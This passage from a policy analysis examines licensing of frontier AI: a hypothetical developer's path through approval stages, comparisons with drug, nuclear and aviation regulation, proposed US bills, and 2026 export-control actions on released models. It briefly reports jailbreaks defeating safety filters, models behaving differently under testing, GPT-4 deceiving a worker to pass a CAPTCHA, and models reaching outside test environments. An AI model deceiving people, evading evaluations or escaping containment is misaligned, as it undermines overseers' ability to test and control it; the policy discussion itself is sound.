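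| Suspension | A plan to correct the fault | What must stop, and for how long |
| Appeal | Its objections to a decision | Nothing, because a tribunal or court decides |

### One developer's path through the stages

Suppose a law requires a license for any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and also requires separate approval for each such model. Larkfield, an invented company, plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 200,000 H100s.

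Larkfield applies on January 10, 2028, and the authority has 90 days to decide. Officials learn that Larkfield's head of research once concealed an incident at another company. They require a different executive to sign the safety reports rather than refusing the license. A team working for the authority then steals a dummy file of weights through a contractor's account. Larkfield closes that route, cuts the number of people who can copy weights to 12, and requires two signatures for each copy. It receives a two-year license on April 9.

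On April 20, Larkfield submits the safety case for its training run. Small models trained by the same methods suggest that the full model will be very good at finding software flaws and no better than existing models at biology. The authority approves the run a month later, on condition that Larkfield pauses halfway to test a saved copy. Training starts on June 1. On July 7, the copy does much better at biology than anyone predicted, and the authority repeats part of its security check before it lets the run continue. The pause lasts five days, and at two dollars per chip-hour the idle chips cost $48 million.

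Training ends on August 17. Larkfield now wants its staff and automated agents to use the model for research. The authority agrees but bars the agents from the internet and requires someone to review the logs every day. Because of the Hugging Face break-in, its inspectors also leave a message in one agent's workspace to test whether another agent can find it.

Before release, outside testers try 1,000 times to get the model's help with a biological weapon, and they succeed four times. Larkfield adds a filter, and the next 3,000 attempts all fail. If those attempts are a fair sample, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. Some attempts could still succeed, and somebody may invent a jailbreak the testers didn't think of. On November 1 the authority permits release through Larkfield's own servers, with identity checks on customers who want biology features.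 It does not allow Larkfield to publish the weights, and it requires new tests every three months, the interval Anderljung and colleagues suggest.

In February 2029 a user posts a jailbreak that defeats the filter. The authority suspends the model's public release but not the company's license, so engineers can work on a repair. Larkfield gets a hearing within two business days, as the owner of a suspended food factory would. It argues that switching off the biology features would be enough, and the hearing officer agrees. Larkfield also challenges the refusal on weights in court and loses, because the authority had evidence for its decision and had explained it. When the license comes up for renewal in April 2030, officials consider both the jailbreak and how quickly Larkfield reported it.

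A real authority might have a less capable staff than the one in this example and might miss its deadlines. Anderljung and colleagues warn that officials without enough expertise can become dependent on the companies they oversee.

Officials would also need a way to stop a company that ignored a suspension. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could perform a very large training run only with a current cryptographic license. The license would expire after a set time, so officials could revoke it by declining to issue another. They could also require an official signature for individual runs. These controls would be much harder to defy than a suspension letter, but they would work only on chips that have the feature, and a clerical error could halt a lawful run.

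### Licensing the company or approving each model

Larkfield needed both a license for itself and approval for its model. A legislature could require just one of these, and Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether a license should apply to the company or to the activity.

A company license suits risks that arise from how a developer works, such as poor security or a habit of ignoring logs. It covers every model the company has, including those the company never sells, and would have been the more useful tool against the July break-in. Its main weakness is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a license because the step is so drastic, which may be why the FDA has rarely used its power to suspend food factories.

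Preclearance lets officials stop one model without closing the company, but it takes far more work. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 operations rises by 17 during 2026. If ten people spent two months reviewing each new model, the reviews would occupy about 28 people all year. A threshold of 10^25 operations would mean 32 new models and occupy about 53 people, more than the 40 safety staff the EU's AI Office had before enforcement began.

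Those figures are based on one review per model, but developers keep changing their models after release. Requiring approval for every update would give the authority several times as much work and may delay security fixes, but if no updates need approval, a company can get a weak version approved and improve it later.

A sensible compromise would license the company and require preclearance only for a model that goes well beyond the models officials have already cleared. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a similar rule and say its main difficulty is that officials would need to know which differences between models matter, since a model trained with less compute than a cleared one may still be more dangerous if it has better data or a new training method. The developer would have to disclose those differences, which are often its most valuable secrets.

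### What other regulators know how to test

Supporters of licensing often point to the regulation of drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft, which shows that governments can run demanding approval systems for a long time. But regulators in those fields have ways to measure danger that an AI regulator mostly lacks.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its plan to the FDA, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must then show in trials that patients who took it did better than similar patients who didn't, on an outcome the company named in advance. The results help predict how the drug will work after approval because the patients in a good trial resemble later patients and the drug remains the same chemical. Tests of an AI model may predict less about its later use, because jailbreakers deliberately look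 for requests that the testers missed. Anderljung and colleagues also note that models can behave differently in testing than in use.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and bases permission at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. The risks can also spread from one user to others, and several companies may share the work of building and adapting a model. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of these difficulties. If they are right, reporting duties could help prepare for a license by showing officials which tests predict trouble.

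Nuclear regulators depend more on calculation than on trials. Engineers list the ways a reactor could lose its cooling and estimate the chance of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI regulator has no complete list of the ways a model could cause a disaster, and no failure rates for most of the known ones. A safety case for a training run can therefore follow the format of a nuclear safety case, but it will rely much more on judgment. The order of decisions is easier to copy. Under the commission's traditional procedure, a company needs a permit to build a plant and then a license to operate it, much as Larkfield needed approval first to train its model and then to use it.

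The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has some of the clearest tests. An airliner's structure must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely unlikely, and engineers aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. The agency issues a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory's ability to reproduce it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats this system as a possible template for AI regulation. A production certificate matters less for AI because a model's weights are easy to copy perfectly, but a regulator would still have to confirm that the public version had the same filters and tools as the version it had tested.

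A regulator needs to understand the product as well as have clear tests for it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after Boeing employees had done much of the review on the agency's behalf. A flight-control system that the FAA had not fully understood contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more, since they would know far more about their models than officials would.

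Anderljung and colleagues offer two less familiar comparisons that fit better. Experimental aircraft may fly before anyone has shown that they meet normal standards, but only with a special certificate and under restrictions, such as staying away from crowded areas. Restricted internal use of a new model is similar. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, follow handling rules, let the government screen people who want access, and admit inspectors. The inspectors check the locks, the staff and the records, without reassessing whether anthrax is dangerous at each visit. An AI regulator could do much the same today, so a license based on security and conduct is easier to justify than one that claims to certify a model as safe.

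### The permits in two American proposals

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote one of the first detailed bills, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), as a model text for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. It combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. These parts support each other, since hardware monitoring could reveal a company that trained without a permit, and liability would give permit holders a reason to do more than the permit required.

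Critics concentrated on the emergency powers, which one said could last for six months. Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, replied in a *letter to the editor of reason magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Two months is still a long time for a company that can't train or sell anything, so a prompt hearing would matter as much as the time limit. The center later wrote a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which *Model Legislation* presents mainly as a set of testing requirements for advanced systems.

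The 2026 proposal is much harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23. It would permanently ban one class of AI and pause work on another, which could later resume under license.

The permanent ban covers "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence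 had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

The charter is a developer's license, and the bill adds preclearance. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Between those two steps, the department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. It would have complete access to a laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The bill therefore covers internal use, which a license required only at release would miss. Inspectors with that much access could have tested how well OpenAI isolated its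 agents.

The secretary of the new department could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. This avoids the main problem with fixed thresholds, but gives one official great power over who needs a charter. At 10^25 operations, the rule would cover models as old as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Congress would at least be granting the power explicitly, which is legally safer than inferring it from the Defense Production Act.

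The penalties are far more severe than any in the state laws. A frontier developer could treat California's maximum fine as a business expense, but under this proposal individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Sanders and Casar would also subject companies to the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

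Penalties that severe need precise definitions, and the bill's definitions are weak. The strongest models of 2026 already match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some of them are superintelligent under the first definition. Roll Call reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve an anti-robot puzzle for it. If that counts as the capacity to deceive, the ban might cover most of the frontier models that the department would otherwise license.

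The end of the pause is also uncertain. A licensing law usually lets existing businesses continue while officials consider their applications, but here work would stop until the department was ready. A president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, and a Congress that wanted a longer pause could withhold the department's budget. A fixed end date, or a rule that let applications proceed if the department missed its deadline, would prevent this. The sponsors may prefer the risk of a long pause to the risk of an unprepared regulator.

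Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improved its chances, though Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI and describes its development as a race, could veto it.

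## Release approvals in the United States in 2026 without a licensing statute

Congress has passed no licensing law for frontier AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks, and it persuaded OpenAI with an informal request to delay the general release of an OpenAI model. Both actions came within a month of an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

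### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital or bank can use such a model to find and repair its weak points, but an attacker can use it to break in. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The article also reported in early May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

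An early draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, Roll Call (2026) reported. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Newsday. David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. Trump signed the version with the shorter review period on June 2.

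Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a review process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask the government whether a model it was still building would qualify. If so, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days and then work with them to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

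The trigger is therefore a test of ability, which avoids the main faults of a compute threshold. But it covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The order also leaves the date of public release open. Its 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, although press reports described a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last or define a trusted partner.

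Every step is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this would leave a gap if a major developer declined to take part. The order also provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only section 3, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

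### How an export control became a release ban

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the restriction applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

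The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, which here broadly means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. A credit card or a US internet address doesn't establish either status. Anthropic would have had to check citizenship or residency documents for each of its hundreds of millions of users. Because the order took effect at once, the company switched both models off for everyone. A few weeks' notice might have let it keep serving American companies that could vouch for their staff.

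Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the danger was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

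The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the milder account, but it at least named the models it used for comparison. Outsiders would need the government's evaluation to judge who was right.

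The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, he withdrew the remaining controls, writing that "a license is no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

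By then Anthropic had made concessions, including a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government a significant amount of compute, staff to work beside the testers, and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick's June 26 letter cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

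Anthropic had to correct a fault before it could offer its product again, just as the owner of a suspended food factory must before reopening. Unlike the factory owner, it did not get a prompt hearing and had to negotiate in private with the department that had shut the product down.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Commerce can act very quickly this way because, as Kessler testified, the letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications.

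The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation was a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that nobody had used these grounds before to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

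Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. American rules already treat some transfers that never cross a border as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to a Russian engineer in its office, that is a "deemed export" to Russia. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology, and notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

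The government could reply that access lets a rival distill the model, which gradually gives the technology away. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But the export rules seem to weaken this argument. Under them, giving a foreigner object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

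As Mayer Brown notes, the order also departed from BIS's long-standing advice that remote access alone is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over such access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An order covering only the model weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but it would have left Fable available to the public.

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. Among other things, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies, whether other companies' models had the same ability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

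One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger is largely limited to arguing that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

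Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on the controls. Another short ban could escape review in the same way, because Commerce can lift it before a judge decides.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

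OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company didn't want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. But it accepted the delay as the best way to a broad release within weeks.

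CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI announced the public launch that night and released the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the idea of a green light, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official said the June order barred mandatory licensing. The official was probably right about OpenAI's legal position, since no known order or statute required the company to wait. But the order's clause on licensing did not prevent Commerce from using export controls against a company that refused.

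At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order. This is the best evidence that companies could be penalized for not following the voluntary process, because it is testimony to Congress from an official responsible for export controls.

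OpenAI might have accepted some delay even without a threat. According to Axios, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut Fable down. Anthropic had also cooperated, and the government was among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but Commerce still imposed the controls three days after the launch. Cooperation may reduce the risk of such an order, but it doesn't remove it.

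### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it wouldn't describe the contents. The benchmark and the threshold were classified under the June order, but the framework was not. An official told Axios that the White House didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

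Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios (Axios, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies would share the review, so no single office would be answerable for it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

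Open models are exempt from review. This protects American developers who compete with Chinese open models, but it makes little sense as a safety rule. OpenAI would face a review of a model it could later withdraw, while another developer could release an equally capable model without review by publishing its weights, which cannot be withdrawn.

Smaller companies had a different complaint. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a worry in the industry that firms outside the meeting would not opt in to a process they knew so little about. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that secrecy and official discretion can suit the leading developers because they help design the rules and choose the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it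 covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Trump took a lighter approach on September 29, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside their test environments. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, a company should monitor its frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

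*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start". The accord raises the possibility of later laws. It neither extends nor ends the June practice of officials approving releases, because none of its four layers involves an official's approval and BIS keeps the power that Kessler described.

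### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics with different politics concluded that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one president having this power alone and in secret. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay a company if the president's family had invested in its competitor.

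Anthropic's earlier treatment gives this fear of favoritism some basis. The Pentagon threatened the company with the Defense Production Act in February, then labeled it a "supply chain risk" in the same dispute. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls. The restrictions on OpenAI's launch are also some evidence that retaliation is not the whole explanation.

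The libertarian Cato Institute opposes any government approval of AI models. Yet in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the informal system a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one. Congress defines what an agency like the FDA may do, and the agency has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and hear appeals. Londoño saw almost none of these constraints in June. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

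Conner and Londoño both want Congress to act, but they favor different laws. Conner wants a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants a narrower law that applies only to significant risks and limits what regulators can do. Anthropic's position is closer to Conner's. On the day it shut Fable down, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

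The events of June fit part of the charge well. OpenAI waited for official consent that no statute required, which is de facto licensing, and officials examined a particular model, which made the process a form of preclearance. Anthropic's case was a withdrawal after release, backed by an actual license requirement for foreign access. It shows that the government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model within hours.

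A lasting system is harder to show, because the evidence comes from two companies in one month, and both had models with unusual cyber abilities. No developer is known to have refused an official request and launched anyway, so nobody knows whether officials would respond with export controls or whether a court would uphold them. Both companies released stronger models within months, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials delayed those models, tested them briefly or left them alone.

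### Compared with a statutory license

The table sets the two actions of June and the later framework beside the usual features of a license that a legislature has created.

| Feature | Statutory license | Export controls on Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 and the August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | In the statute or the agency's rules | None for judging an AI model | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
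| Reasons | A written decision | No specific details in the letter, some verbal evidence | An unnamed source's account of GPT-5.6's abilities |
| Deadline | A fixed time to decide | None for lifting the controls | None known for GPT-5.6, up to 30 days in the framework |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court | One lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
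| Oversight by Congress | Congress defines the power and funds the agency | Letters and questions afterwards, under a broad older statute | Letters and questions afterwards |

The missing standard is the most serious problem, because the other safeguards depend on it. A developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and a judge can't easily decide whether officials applied a rule correctly if only the government knows it. The government has good reason to classify some of the benchmark, since a list of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train for the test. But it could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures and the consequences of passing the threshold.

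The 30-day period may not work as a deadline. The Brennan Center asks what happens if testers haven't finished by then, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix. A voluntary process would seem to let the company go ahead, but a company that remembers June might well wait. The agencies may also struggle to keep to the schedule, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three responsible for the benchmark, had lost a third of its staff.

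An appeal is especially difficult when officials deny having made a decision. If OpenAI had wanted to challenge the delay of GPT-5.6, the White House could have answered that it had only made a request. Anthropic at least had a written order that a court could examine.

The informal process did have the advantage of speed. OpenAI waited 13 days, and Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18, while a statutory authority might take months to hire testers and write rules before it reviewed its first model. But both companies could send experts to Washington and reach the Secretary of Commerce directly. A smaller developer without that access might wait much longer, with no published deadline for a decision.

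## Powers between a register and a license

In June 2026, officials had few written rules to follow when they influenced the release of two companies' models. Several bills in Congress would put such powers into law. These bills would do more than register developers, but most would not require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed proposal for powers between a register and a license. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It would license the auditors who examine the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would rely on government tests.

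If an official does nothing, a developer that needs a license must wait, but under most of the powers in the table it can carry on.

| Power | Who acts first | Evidence needed | Speed | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | The auditor, once licensed | Its professional judgment | A report at least every six months | With no licensed auditor, the duty to hire one never begins |
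| Government tests (Risk Evaluation Act) | The Energy Department | Test results | Testing starts within 90 days of enactment | Accounts of the bill differ |
| Correction of a fault (FRONTIER Act, July text) | The auditor | A weakness in the developer's practices | 30 days for the developer's response to reach Commerce | The developer can decline the advice |
| Emergency stop (FRONTIER Act) | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | At once | The model stays in use |

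### Licensing the auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Further duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
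| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register every year, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both financial tests, so an independent laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the law to cheaper models that gained a dangerous ability.

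The compliance auditor would check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass. The independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to judgment, since an IVO could accept a very risky model because it might cure diseases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the bill's flexibility is a strength, because detailed technical standards in a statute would not keep up with the technology.

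To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. This gives IVOs good reason to examine models thoroughly, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

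The system would start slowly. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the rules for auditors would be due by August 28. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the Under Secretary issued that license at the start of 2028, the developer would have until the start of 2029 to hire, and the first report might not arrive until the summer of 2029.

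### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, since the bill sets aside no public money for the work. A compliance auditor's pay may not depend on its findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

Even a fixed fee leaves an auditor with a reason to please its client, which can hire someone else next time. The pressure would be unusually strong with so few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An auditor with two of them as equal clients could lose half its income over one honest report. Financial auditing has had the same problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more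 than half of it for services other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove that an IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could cost more than any of them could pay. But this protection would leave the loss of its license as the main penalty for a careless IVO, and the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misreports a finding.

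Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods, and wants them to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom is hardly neutral, since its staff developed the idea a decade ago, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a staff member's opinion article in the Washington Examiner. But competition improves a service in the ways its buyers want, and a developer about to release a model may want a lenient auditor. The bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether IVOs were independent and numerous enough, which would help expose this problem but not fix it.

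Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that the government do the auditing at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are so few laboratories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, so the examiners would not have to choose their own standard.

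A cheaper remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign each developer an IVO and pay the IVOs from a fee charged to all developers. An IVO would then not risk losing a client. Industry had almost the opposite complaint from the critics, objecting to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

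### Mandatory government tests

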